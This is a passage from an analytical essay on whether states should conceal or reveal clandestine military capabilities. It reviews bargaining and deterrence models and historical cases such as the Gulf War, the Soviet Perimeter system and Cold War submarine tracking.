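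Fearon's account doesn't establish that silence was the better choice for Japan. Applying the countermeasure condition would require evidence of how much worse Japan expected to do if Russia was warned and reinforced its forces, and whether that loss was greater than the harm both sides expected from the war.

### When proof is free but gives away the plan

In Lindsey's own model, war still occurs even though proof is as easy as possible. B has an obvious plan of attack, whose prospects both sides know, and an alternative whose prospects only B knows. A strong B's alternative is better than the obvious plan even if A prepares for it. A middling B's alternative is just as good as the obvious plan, so it helps only if it surprises A. A weak B's alternative is worse than the obvious plan.

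A first makes an offer. B can accept it, start a war, or prove what capability it has. Proving it doesn't directly reduce B's payoff, and the proof is completely credible. If B proves its capability, the two sides settle and split the gain from avoiding war evenly. If B starts a war, each side chooses its plan without seeing the other's, and A does best if it prepared for the attack B makes.

When war is costly enough, B always reveals what it has and there is peace. Peace also holds if A thinks B is likely enough to be strong, because A then makes a generous offer. If A thinks B is unlikely to be strong and war costs somewhat less, a strong B always fights, a middling B reveals itself, and a weak B sometimes fights. If war costs even less, all three types of B sometimes fight. When B fights, it could have proved its strength instead, but the settlement it would have got is worth less to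 it than fighting while A may be defending the wrong place.

The weak B fights for a similar reason. If it proved its weakness, it would get a poor settlement, but while A worries that B has a strong alternative plan, A has to divert some of its forces to defend against that plan. War can therefore result from overestimating an opponent as well as from underestimating one. In the simpler bargaining models, overestimating B only leads A to offer it more.

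War occurs in this model only if both strong and weak types sometimes fight. If only strong states attacked, A could infer from the attack which plan to expect, and B would do better to reveal its strength and settle. A can therefore ensure peace with an offer that is good enough for a weak B, because once the weak type has settled, a strong B can no longer be mistaken for a weak one that is bluffing. This reverses the usual risk-return trade-off, in which only an offer that satisfies the strongest opponent guarantees peace. A may still refuse to make the offer, hoping that a weak B will reveal itself and settle for less.

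Lindsey finds that war is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable. When surprise is worth very little, the side with the secret capability (B) prefers to reveal it, and when surprise is worth a great deal, the other side (A) makes a generous offer to avoid being surprised.

His example of a hidden strong plan is the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, roughly the level that both sides thought the United States would not tolerate. The Americans therefore secretly planned to go around the Iraqi army through the western desert, where they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. Iraq apparently gave almost no thought to this possibility and put its best forces in Kuwait and more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches.

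The United States could easily have shown Iraq that the plan was feasible. The plan depended partly on satellite navigation, and more than 80% of the American receivers were commercial models that Iraqi agents could have bought in shops. Iraq could have tested the desert by driving a few vehicles across it. But the warning would also have let Iraq move its troops. The case is good evidence that a state may hide something it could easily prove. It is weaker evidence that secrecy caused the war, because nobody knows whether Saddam Hussein would have left Kuwait if he had known about the plan. It is also weaker evidence about great-power war, because Iraq was not a great power.

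The case of overestimated strength does involve two great powers. In early 1756, Britain and France were already fighting in North America, and the British feared an invasion across the English Channel. France had no troop transports in its Channel ports but pretended to be preparing them. So Britain kept a stronger fleet at home than it needed and left Minorca, its Mediterranean base, poorly defended. France attacked the island, and Britain declared war when the news reached London. Lindsey thinks the war might well have been avoided if Britain had sent a proper force to Minorca. That may be too hopeful given the fighting in America, but the French deception clearly made the attack more attractive.

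Lindsey also cites a survey by Barton Whaley of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968. In nearly three-quarters of them, the direction or location of the attack was a surprise. This supports his choice to model hidden plans rather than hidden mobilisation. The survey provides little evidence about how often hidden plans lead to war, because it includes no cases in which a state had a secret plan and settled peacefully.

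### Secret arming and spying

The models so far start with one state knowing something the other does not. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask where that difference comes from. In their models, two states begin with no private information, invest in their militaries, and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight a war whose outcome depends on what both have built. Meirowitz and Sartori find that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about exactly how much they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war.

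It is hard for a state to stay predictable when its rival cannot see its arms purchases. Suppose state A cannot see what state B buys. If A expected B to build a strong force and offered it generous terms, B could get those terms without spending the money, so A would have no reason to keep expecting a strong force. But if A expected B to build nothing and offered poor terms, B could arm in secret and profit from fighting a rival that had underestimated it. Neither expectation can last, so B ends up arming by an amount that A cannot predict.

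Openness would solve the problem here, unlike in Lindsey's model. Lindsey reports that Meirowitz and Sartori find a peaceful equilibrium when states can reveal their military capabilities perfectly. The two models reach different results because they involve different kinds of secrets. A larger army is useful even against an opponent that knows its size, while a plan to attack in the north is much less useful once the opponent has moved its defences there. Inspections that count tanks might therefore reduce the risk of war without removing the dangers of secret plans or clandestine capabilities.

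A hidden advantage may also be knowledge of the rival's secrets, such as Japan's intelligence on Russian forces. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who has a secret source and wants the target to think she has none. At first she holds back, even when she could use what she knows. The target then acts more openly, which makes the source more valuable and more tempting to use. Eventually she acts on it, and the target stops believing she is ignorant. A state that is quiet about its intelligence may therefore be saving it for a more valuable occasion.

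Some kinds of strength are hard to build secretly. *Private Strength and Public Signals* (Boudreau and Roy, 2025), a work in progress, models two countries in a territorial dispute, each unsure of the other's strength. Either can recruit more soldiers before the conflict, but people's willingness to join depends partly on how strong the army is, so recruiting means disclosing some of that strength. The rival may partly observe the build-up. The paper examines how much a country should disclose, given its initial strength, the size of the territory and what potential recruits want. A secret weapons laboratory also has to hire people, but it does not face this trade-off in the same way.

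### Showing strength by accepting a handicap

A state may also be able to show its strength by weakening itself. *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* (Reich, 2022) models a state that knows its own strength and makes a rival a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and can deliberately reduce its own ability to fight at the same time. If a strong state can still expect to do well with the handicap but a weak one would lose most of its chance of winning, the weak state will not risk copying it. Stronger states then accept larger handicaps, and the rival is more likely to back down when it sees a larger one. Some risk of war has to remain to deter imitators.

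Reich's example is Abraham Lincoln's decision in the summer of 1862 to delay the Emancipation Proclamation. Union armies had just suffered a series of defeats near Richmond, and Britain and France were considering intervening on the Confederate side. Lincoln had come to see emancipation as a military necessity. His secretary of state, William Seward, warned that announcing it then would look desperate, so Lincoln waited until after the Union victory at Antietam. On Reich's reading, Lincoln put off a useful measure to show that the Union could win without it.

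The case does not show that the handicap itself worked. The victory at Antietam pushed Britain away from intervention, and it would probably have made the Union look stronger even if Lincoln had not delayed the proclamation. When the proclamation came, British newspapers still mocked it as a desperate move, and two senior British ministers renewed their calls for action.

A strong state should accept a handicap to signal its strength if the loss of fighting power would hurt a weak state more, and feign weakness if it would hurt a strong state more. Reich notes that Slantchev assumes the loss hurts strong states more. In the worked example, A's mobilisation cuts a strong B's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and a weak B's by only 4. Revealing a clandestine capability looks more like Slantchev's case, because a state without one has nothing to lose to countermeasures.

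A state with a secret weapon could instead accept some other handicap, such as pulling back part of its conventional forces. This might persuade its rival that it is strong without revealing why, so the rival would not know which countermeasure to develop. The rival could still mobilise or step up its spying. The withdrawal would also have to be risky enough that a weak state would not try it, and a rival that had never suspected a secret weapon might take it for weakness.

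## Why deterrence needs the rival to know

Deterrence works by making a rival expect that an attack will fail or that it will lose more than it gains. A capability the rival has never heard of does not change that expectation, so it deters nobody, however powerful it is. In the running example, if A cannot tell whether B has a 70% or a 30% chance of winning, it is just as likely to attack in either case.

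The argument is valid but applies to fewer cases than it seems to. States can prevent war in ways other than deterring a rival, and a rival may take into account capabilities that it cannot identify.

### The Doomsday Machine and Perimeter

The best-known version of the argument comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. A rogue American general who has never heard of the machine orders an attack. The Soviet ambassador reveals the machine only after the order is given, though his premier had meant to announce it the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that the machine serves no purpose if it is kept secret.

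This is the pure case because secrecy brought no benefit. Green and Long note that the machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it. It was also useful only for deterrence, since destroying the world does nothing for a country that has already been attacked. A secret ability to jam enemy radars, by contrast, can still help win a war that it failed to prevent.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public account of how it worked. In a crisis, the general staff would send part of the missiles' unlock codes to a special radio station. If equipment there detected both nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff, it would transmit a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles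 away. During a 30-minute flight, the rockets would send firing signals to the nuclear missiles below, bypassing local crews if necessary. American intelligence tracked a test of the system on 13 November 1984, but the test looked like two ordinary missile launches.

It is unclear how automatic the system was. Blair describes a small team that only had to carry out mechanical procedures. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in a KPBS interview (2009), says instead that the authority to launch would pass to a junior official in a bunker. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report a similar disagreement among former Soviet officials. General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger but abandoned it as too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military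 had deployed one, to be switched on only in a crisis. The evidence for the command rockets is therefore much better than the evidence for a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

The Soviets did not tell Washington about Perimeter. According to Thompson, they did not even tell their own arms negotiators. *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (ABC News) reports that when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

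Thompson gives three reasons why the Soviets kept quiet about Perimeter. They were secretive by habit, and they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system. They had also built it largely to restrain themselves. If Soviet radars showed an incoming attack, the leadership might have about ten minutes to decide whether to fire back, and the warning might be false. Leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths could wait to find out whether the attack was real.

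If Thompson is right, a secret capability like Perimeter can help prevent a war without deterring anyone abroad, because only the Soviet leaders had to know about it. But he cites no crisis in which they waited to launch because they had it, and Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch rose in a crisis. Secrecy could also have made war more likely. If American leaders had believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, they would have had a reason to strike first that they would not have had if they knew about Perimeter. The United States kept an airborne command post flying throughout the Cold War for much the same purpose as Perimeter, and it told the Soviets about it.

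Russia now talks about the system openly. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, according to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. Yesina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System*, reports that British and Danish journalists searched Russian procurement records and found large deliveries of building materials to an underground command site in the Urals between 2018 and 2024. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, writes that the site is part of a system that people call Perimeter or the Dead Hand, "not quite correctly", and that the system never went away.

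### A reputation for hidden strength

The possibility of secret capabilities can deter a rival. Suppose state B's visible forces give it a 30% chance of winning a war against state A, but A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is hiding a capability that adds 40 percentage points. A then puts B's chance of winning at 40%. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs A 10, the suspicion lowers the value of war to A from 60 to 50. If A already holds a share worth 55, the suspicion deters it from attacking.

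B's reputation for hidden strength would deter A just as much if B had nothing to hide. A particular weapon that A doesn't know about adds nothing to this deterrence, so B could cancel the weapon or double its power without changing A's behaviour. The reputation must come from something A has seen, such as earlier weapons that B revealed or used by surprise. Firm bargaining is poor evidence of hidden strength, because a weak B can bluff.

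### Why silence is not always read as weakness

Some argue that such doubts should not last. Suppose B's payoff from war is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60, and B can prove its strength without loss. If B stayed silent whatever its payoff, A would assume the average, 40. B would therefore prove its strength if its payoff were 60. A would then know that a silent B had a payoff of only 20 or 40, or 30 on average, so B would also prove its strength if its payoff were 40. Only the weakest B would have nothing to gain from proof, so A could infer from silence that B's payoff was 20.

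Economists call this unravelling. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a 1981 paper by Grossman for the general argument and a 1992 paper by Sobel for its application to military strength. If the argument always held, every strong state would disclose its strength, and hidden advantages would hardly exist.

One condition for unravelling is that A knows what B could have proved. If A has never imagined that anyone could track its submarines, A can infer nothing from B's silence. Unravelling therefore applies to shallow secrets but not to deep ones.

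B must also gain more than it loses by proving its strength. In the example, a B worth 60 gains 20 from proof when all the others are silent. If it would lose 25 to countermeasures, it will keep quiet, and A can no longer take silence as a sign of weakness. Slantchev (2014) says in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that unambiguous proof of a capability is rare for this reason.

A rival may not believe a state that merely claims to have a secret capability, because a weak state could make the same claim. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet ambassador truthfully announces that a doomsday machine exists, and an American general dismisses it as a trick. Green and Long expect similar disbelief if a state simply told its rival that it could switch off the rival's missiles.

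Costly signals fall between a mere claim and a full demonstration, and Slantchev shows that their effect depends on how much the sender loses by sending them. In his example, a challenger gains 10 if it escalates a crisis and the defender gives in, but a strong challenger loses 5 by escalating and a weak one loses 11. The weak challenger would end up worse off even if the defender gave in, so only the strong one escalates. The defender then gives in, and a challenger that doesn't escalate reveals that it is weak. If the weak challenger loses only 7 by escalating, it gains 3 overall from a successful bluff. Unless the defender is already fairly sure that the challenger is strong, weak challengers then sometimes bluff, and the defender resists 15% of the time. Resistance leads to war when the challenger is strong.

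A state may also face more than one adversary. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a theoretical paper, considers a country with one adversary that would attack it if it were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Proof of the country's strength could deter the first but provoke the second, so it may do best to leave both unsure. Whether ambiguity is the best choice depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

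### Deterrence by doubt

Baliga and Sjöström argue that a state may also stay silent because proof of its weapons may make it look dangerous. In their model, a big power, A, does not know whether a small power, B, has nuclear or similar weapons. B first decides whether to start a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, A decides whether to attack. A small share of Bs are "crazy", meaning they might, for instance, pass the weapons to terrorists. Inspectors can see whether B has weapons but not whether it is crazy.

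Suppose that A's payoff from attacking an unarmed B is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50, and that the payoff is 60 lower if B is armed. If A leaves an armed B alone, A's payoff is −100 if B is crazy and −20 if it is not. One B in ten is crazy, so leaving an armed B alone gives A −28 on average. A therefore attacks a B that it knows to be armed only if its payoff from attacking an unarmed B would be above 32. Half of all As are doves, which never attack, and 18% are hawks, which attack even an armed B. The other 32% are opportunists, which attack only if they think that B is probably unarmed.

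For its part, B loses 100 in an attack if it is unarmed but only 10 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs it 20 and succeeds half the time. If inspections cost almost nothing, Baliga and Sjöström's formulas give two possible outcomes:

| | B's weapons are always revealed | B's weapons are never revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal B starts a programme | 100% | 42% |
| Chance that B ends up armed | 50% | 24% |
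| Chance that A attacks | 34% | 44% |

When A can see what B has, B has a strong reason to arm, because half of all As would attack it if it were unarmed and only 18% would if it were armed. When A cannot see, B arms less often because A's doubt gives it some protection even without weapons. An armed B keeps quiet because A may take disclosure as a sign that B is crazy, and A would attack in 90% of cases if it thought so. That inference is reasonable, since a crazy B has more to gain from being left alone with its weapons.

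Baliga and Sjöström emphasise that ambiguity can reduce the spread of weapons and leave both sides better off, as it does here for every kind of A and for a normal B. But in this example it also makes an attack more likely. Ambiguity deters only As that would gain less than about 6 from attacking, whereas known weapons would deter every A that would gain less than 32. If most opportunists stood to gain little from attacking, ambiguity could reduce attacks as well. The model is therefore better evidence that ambiguity can replace some weapons than that it prevents attacks.

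The disclosure argument still largely holds. Doubt about whether state B is armed deters its rival, A, only because B really does arm some of the time and A knows this. A therefore has to suspect the capability, even if it need not be certain. Saddam Hussein relied on such suspicion when he refused to make clear that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction.

In some versions of the game, what A says beforehand affects how much it learns. Opportunists demand inspections because they want to know whether it is safe to attack, even though B will then certainly try to arm. Doves and hawks have already decided whether to attack and want B to stay unarmed, so they send a conciliatory message. This stops working if hawks are too common, because B then arms whatever A says.

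Baliga and Sjöström's main example of an armed state that keeps quiet is Israel, which has never publicly acknowledged having nuclear weapons. They cite the view that this policy, often called nuclear opacity, creates a deterrent without the sanctions or regional arms race that declaring the weapons might bring. But the case fits their model only loosely, because most governments already believe that Israel has the weapons. Israel mainly withholds official confirmation, along with the details of its arsenal. The case suggests that a deterrent can work without an announcement, but it provides little evidence about whether one can work when the rival has no idea that it exists.

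### Knowing about a weapon and expecting its use

A rival that knows about a weapon may still doubt that it works or that its owner would use it. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B has a certain weapon, a 50% chance that it works if B has it, and a 20% chance that B would use it if it works. A then puts the chance of suffering its effects at 9%. Proof that the weapon exists would raise this only to 10%, while proof that B would use it if it works would raise it to 45%. Revealing that a weapon exists therefore adds most to deterrence when the rival mainly doubts its existence.

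Rivals have known about Russia's six nuclear "super weapons" since Vladimir Putin announced them in 2018, but they may doubt that the weapons work or that Moscow would use them. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) cites reports of technical problems and delays with some of them. Russian officials have also alternated between threatening to use nuclear weapons and playing down the threat. A successful test would show that a weapon works but not that Moscow would fire it. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Doomsday Machine is triggered automatically, which removes any doubt about its use, but it cannot deter the Americans because they do not know it exists.

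Failures of deterrence are hard to interpret when the rival doesn't know about the capability. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American crews dropped practice depth charges and grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, so the torpedo did not deter them. Disclosure would not necessarily have stopped the pursuit, because the Americans might have tried a safer method or considered the submarine a more urgent target.

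In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, although it was widely thought to have nuclear weapons. Their leaders may have doubted that the weapons existed, or they may have been confident that Israel would not use them over the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which it had occupied in 1967. An open declaration would have helped deter them only in the first case. To blame secrecy for an attack, a historian needs evidence that the attacker's leaders did not know about the capability and would have held back if they had. The dispute over China's secrecy in Korea in 1950 raises the same problem.

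Successful deterrence is no easier to interpret. Burr and Savranskaya describe a 1995 study by BDM, a Pentagon contractor, which concluded that American analysts had underestimated how strongly the Soviet leadership was deterred from using nuclear weapons. A Soviet defence ministry study had found in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. The Soviets could have reached that finding from the American forces they already knew about. Perimeter, by contrast, can hardly have deterred the American leaders of the 1980s if, like Secretary of State George Shultz, they were never told it existed.

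## How states decide what to reveal

A state can deter a rival only with strength that the rival knows about or suspects, but revealing a clandestine capability may destroy it. Scholars have mostly expected states to choose secrecy. *Conceal or Reveal?* qualifies that view with a theory of when states will deliberately reveal such capabilities. Governments claim to do both. Green and Long quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." It is harder to decide which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

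### War, crisis and long competition

In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast interview, Austin Long argues that a state in a major war will simply use a secret capability to win. In a crisis, it may reveal the capability to stop its rival from attacking, but the gain may not last. A rival that backs down in a territorial dispute can fix the weakness it has just learned about and reopen the dispute two years later. The state has then used up a valuable weapon for two years of peace. Revealing a capability in a crisis therefore works best when the state can turn it into something lasting, which Long calls locking in the gain.

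Long thinks this is easier in a long peacetime competition, where a state can influence what its rival builds. A rival that cancels a submarine programme, or spends ten years on a defence it would not otherwise have wanted, can't get that time and money back when the revealed capability becomes obsolete. Holmes, a professor at the US Naval War College, adds in his review of the article (*Article Review 145*, 2020) that a display of strength also influences other countries. They tend to side with a likely winner, so the display may bring in allies or loosen the rival's alliances.

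Some of these competitive benefits have little to do with preventing war. A rival that wastes money on the wrong weapons is weaker, but not obviously less likely to fight. The theory is mainly about when disclosure benefits the disclosing state, so evidence that a disclosure was worthwhile is not by itself evidence that it made war less likely.

### Uniqueness and countermeasures

Two variables govern the choice. The first is how unique the capability is, meaning whether the state has another way to do the same job, such as getting warning of an attack or threatening a particular target. The second is how well the state expects its rival to respond with countermeasures. Together they give four combinations:

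| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | Conceal: submarine tracking in the 1960s, CANOPY WING (alleged) | Mixed: perhaps stealth aircraft |
| One of several | Mixed: perhaps an ordinary software flaw | Reveal: intercepts of Soviet air defences, 1983 |

The theory firmly predicts only that states will conceal unique, fragile capabilities and reveal replaceable, durable ones. The two mixed examples are inferences from it. A state that knows of many flaws in its rival's software could lose one and still have others, but the rival might fix a revealed flaw with a few lines of code. Long notes that a way into a computer network with no outside connections would be rarer and possibly also easy to block, so a state would have reason to conceal it.

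A simple calculation, not taken from the article, shows how the two variables work together. Suppose B plans 20 years ahead and puts the chance of war at 2% a year. As in the running example, its secret capability makes war worth 20 more to it, so the secret is worth an average of 0.4 a year. If B reveals the capability, it gains political benefits worth 0.5 a year until A finds a countermeasure, and then it loses both those benefits and the military advantage. If A needs nine years, B gains 4.5 and loses 4.4 over the remaining eleven, so revealing it is slightly better. If A needs less time, B should keep the secret.

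Suppose B has another weapon that could do three quarters of the job. Losing the capability would then reduce the value of war by only 5, and disclosure would be worthwhile even if A needed only four years. But if B has no substitute and the chance of war is 10% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if A needs more than 16 years. This fits Long's view that states should be more willing to reveal when war looks distant. The calculation assumes that disclosure does not change the chance of war. The case for disclosure would be stronger if it deterred A and weaker if it provoked A.

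### How well the cases fit

The clearest case for disclosure came in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The Reagan administration released intercepted recordings of Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. Green and Long suggest that this gave away little, because the ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique, and countering it would have required expensive new procedures and encryption. The Soviet Air Defence Forces were also slow to change and powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

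The case supports the theory's account of what a state loses through disclosure, though Green and Long offer it only as a possible explanation. The case provides no evidence that disclosure deters, because the benefit was a propaganda victory. Proof of who had shot down an airliner gave Moscow no reason to think that the United States would do better in a war.

CANOPY WING, the alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command, is the clearest case for concealment, but the evidence about the programme is much thinner. Green and Long argue that Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. They add that the Soviets may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. But their account relies on East German intelligence sources, who could have exaggerated the programme or mistaken a plan for a working system. If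 those sources were right, one of Moscow's allies had found out about the programme, so it did not stay secret for long.

Submarine tracking is the most informative case, because the United States hid this capability in one period and advertised it in another. In the 1960s, according to Long, tracking was one of the few ways American leaders could get warning of a major war, and they thought the Soviets could fairly easily fix the weakness that made it possible. The spy John Walker and his associates in the US Navy then gave the secret away. The Soviets responded with longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay close to home under the protection of other Soviet forces.

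By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its tracking ability and was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines. Navy leaders then spoke much more openly about the capability, including in testimony to Congress. Long recalls a former policymaker saying the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial strength too high to climb. He considers the disclosures fairly effective.

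Expectations about the Soviet response can explain both choices, but they may have been wrong both times. Long describes the Soviet response to Walker's information as very expensive and slow, although the Americans had expected an easy fix. As for the 1980s, an introduction to Cote's history of antisubmarine warfare dates the arrival of truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the middle of that decade. Such errors would not refute the theory, because it is about what leaders expect, but a government that used it as a guide might still reveal a capability it should have hidden.

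It is also unclear how much the Soviets learned from American openness in the 1980s. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, wrote that American forces would attack Soviet missile submarines even in a non-nuclear war. Many observers thought this was new. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, surveyed congressional hearings and other official statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that officials had implied the same thing throughout. They had occasionally denied any such plan, but Perse doubts that Moscow believed the denials.

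Perse studied what the United States said it would do, not proof that it could find the submarines, so his survey does not refute Long. It does make the effect of the later disclosures hard to isolate. The Soviets had Walker's information, had long expected such attacks and were already preparing to defend their submarines. In a covering memorandum to Perse's study, the naval analyst Bradford Dismukes saw little reason to expect any new American declaration to change Soviet plans much.

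Long admits that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to account for a state's ability to keep a secret. This is a serious omission, since a state that expects a leak loses less by revealing the secret first. States also reveal information unintentionally. *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight*, from the American research centre CNA, describes how its own analysts in the 1970s drew insights into Soviet plans from published naval journals.

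### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state may be able to show what a capability does while hiding how it works. The main example is the American treatment of stealth in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, which revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. The Americans then had a better idea of what the Soviets were looking for and could feed them false information. In 1986 a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information on stealth.

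The claim that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth comes from one of the deception's chief architects, whom Green and Long cite. He knew the operation well but had an interest in presenting it as a success. The evidence that it worked is a CIA assessment that found no Soviet counter-stealth system by 1988. That was early to expect one, because the Air Force released a photograph of its F-117 stealth aircraft only late that year. The assessment also found that what the Soviets had learned helped them anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research on countering stealth. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2 stealth bomber as a success against the Soviet Union, but the Cold War ended too soon afterwards to provide much of a test.

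Holmes thinks governments should use this middle course more often. He points out that the Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to do something, while the article often uses the word to mean equipment. A navy could show that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away while keeping the technical details of the missile and its sensors secret.

He also doubts that complete secrecy is always best, even in war, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Green and Long describe a similar problem among planners. One participant in American war games called secret weapons "magic pixie dust". In some of these games, even classified ones, participants aren't told what the weapons are and have to trust that they exist and will work.

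A paper from Air University (2021) cites modelling by Vicki Bier, Nikhil Dighe and Jun Zhuang in which partial secrecy can deter better than either full disclosure or complete secrecy. According to Bier, defences often have gaps. If the defender reveals the defence's overall strength but hides the gaps, the attacker must either prepare to overcome all of it or risk striking in the wrong place. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications along the German border before the Second World War, lacked this protection because Germany knew the defences in detail, including that they stopped at the Belgian border. Partial secrecy works better for gaps that a state can hide, such as blind spots in a sensor network, than for gaps in a line of forts.

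Showing what a secret capability can do is risky because the rival learns that the capability exists and has a reason to look for the weakness it exploits. For some capabilities, the effect also reveals much of the method. If a state names the positions of its rival's submarines to prove it can find them, the rival will check how much noise they make, who knows their routes and whether its codes are safe. Stealth gives away less, because knowing that an aircraft is hard to see on radar does not tell an enemy how to detect it.

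Weak states also benefit from partial disclosure. Holmes observes that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while the better American ships looked unimpressive because they kept theirs inside the hull. He thinks China benefits in the same way from showing off modern destroyers without revealing how well they would fight. A rival that knows this should discount any display that hides the details, even when the strength is real.

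### The danger of being copied

A rival may copy a capability instead of countering it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raise this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. The second variable doesn't cover copying because it measures how easily the rival can defend itself. A weapon can be very hard to defend against and still fairly easy to imitate once rivals know it is possible. The theory would place such a weapon among the safer ones to reveal, but its owner could end up facing the same weapon in enemy hands.

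One could extend the theory by counting the rival's ability to copy the weapon as part of its response. This works reasonably well for two states, but a third state may also copy the weapon, and the original owner may face that threat long after the first competition ends. The danger is greatest when imitators are held back mainly by not knowing that such a weapon is possible, and smaller when they know the aim but lack the factories, materials or skilled people to achieve it.

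Rivals can copy capabilities that a state never chose to reveal. On the International Security podcast, the former NATO official E.J. Herold cites China's J-20 fighter, which he calls a lookalike of the American F-35 that drew on information stolen from Lockheed Martin. Long replies that it is unclear how much sensitive technology the Chinese obtained beyond the basic shape. He adds that a government that knows a rival has broken into its computers can plant false information there.

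### Revealing a weapon to provoke a response

Green and Long treat the rival's response as a drawback of disclosure. Mahnken (2020), who heads a defence research institute in Washington, treats it in *Selective Disclosure* as something a state may want. He distinguishes standard programmes, which rivals can watch from the start, from classified programmes, which delay their response. In what he calls selective disclosure, a state reveals something to provoke a response that benefits the state.

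A state could show off a technology that it knows to be a dead end and hope that a rival wastes money on it. It could also reveal an ageing capability to get some remaining value out of it, or hint at a capability that does not exist. Mahnken uses American bombers, the F-117 and a series of missile-defence tests as case studies of different ways to disclose a capability.

He suggests five criteria for deciding whether to reveal a capability. A government should ask how much the rival thinks the capability changes the military balance and how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react. It should also estimate how quickly the rival could counter the capability, how much effort that would take, and how soon the government itself could take the next step. The last criterion is a useful addition to uniqueness, because a state with no substitute today may still lose little by disclosure if a better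 version will be ready before the rival catches up.

A state may reveal a capability to push a rival into costly countermeasures, but the disclosure can also make war more likely. Mahnken suggests that the United States might benefit if its rivals worried about the security of their nuclear deterrents, because they would then spend more on protecting those weapons and less on conventional forces. Rivals might respond that way, but a government that doubts its second-strike capability also has more reason to use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis, before it loses them.

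Each time a rival discovers that a state has hinted at weapons it does not have, the rival has more reason to dismiss that state's next disclosure, including one meant to prevent an attack.

### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

In 1982 the US Air Force's director of plans asked the research organisation RAND whether revealing secret capabilities could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis. In the published answer, *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, Lewis (1989) mostly doubts that it would help in a crisis. To stop a slide towards war, the revelation would have to shock the rival's top leaders, who would also have to believe it and understand what it meant. Lewis expects few capabilities to meet that standard.

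Even a spectacular disclosure might fail to end a crisis. The people best able to appreciate a new technology are specialists on the rival's intelligence and operational staffs, and their assessment may be weakened or distorted before it reaches the country's leaders. Those leaders may also have political reasons for acting that a change in the military balance does not remove. Even if the disclosure ends the crisis, the rival will start working on countermeasures and the quarrel may return, which is essentially Long's objection.

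Lewis is more hopeful about occasional disclosures in quieter times, which could build a reputation for hidden strength. After a few surprises, enemy planners may start to worry about other weapons they have not detected, and their leaders may trust favourable estimates less. Lewis expects the effect to be modest and the programme hard to run. The United States would need to know in detail how the Soviets assessed its forces, have channels the Soviets trusted, and avoid looking like a habitual schemer.

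He also notes that officials usually have a fairly good idea of the harm disclosure would do, because they considered it when they classified the programme, but they can only guess how disclosure would affect the enemy. That may help explain why governments lean towards secrecy, though it does not show that they are wrong to do so.

A more recent study, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, is more favourable to disclosure in a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published it in 2024. It uses a formal model of an aggressor and a defender in long-term competition, and identifies three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability.

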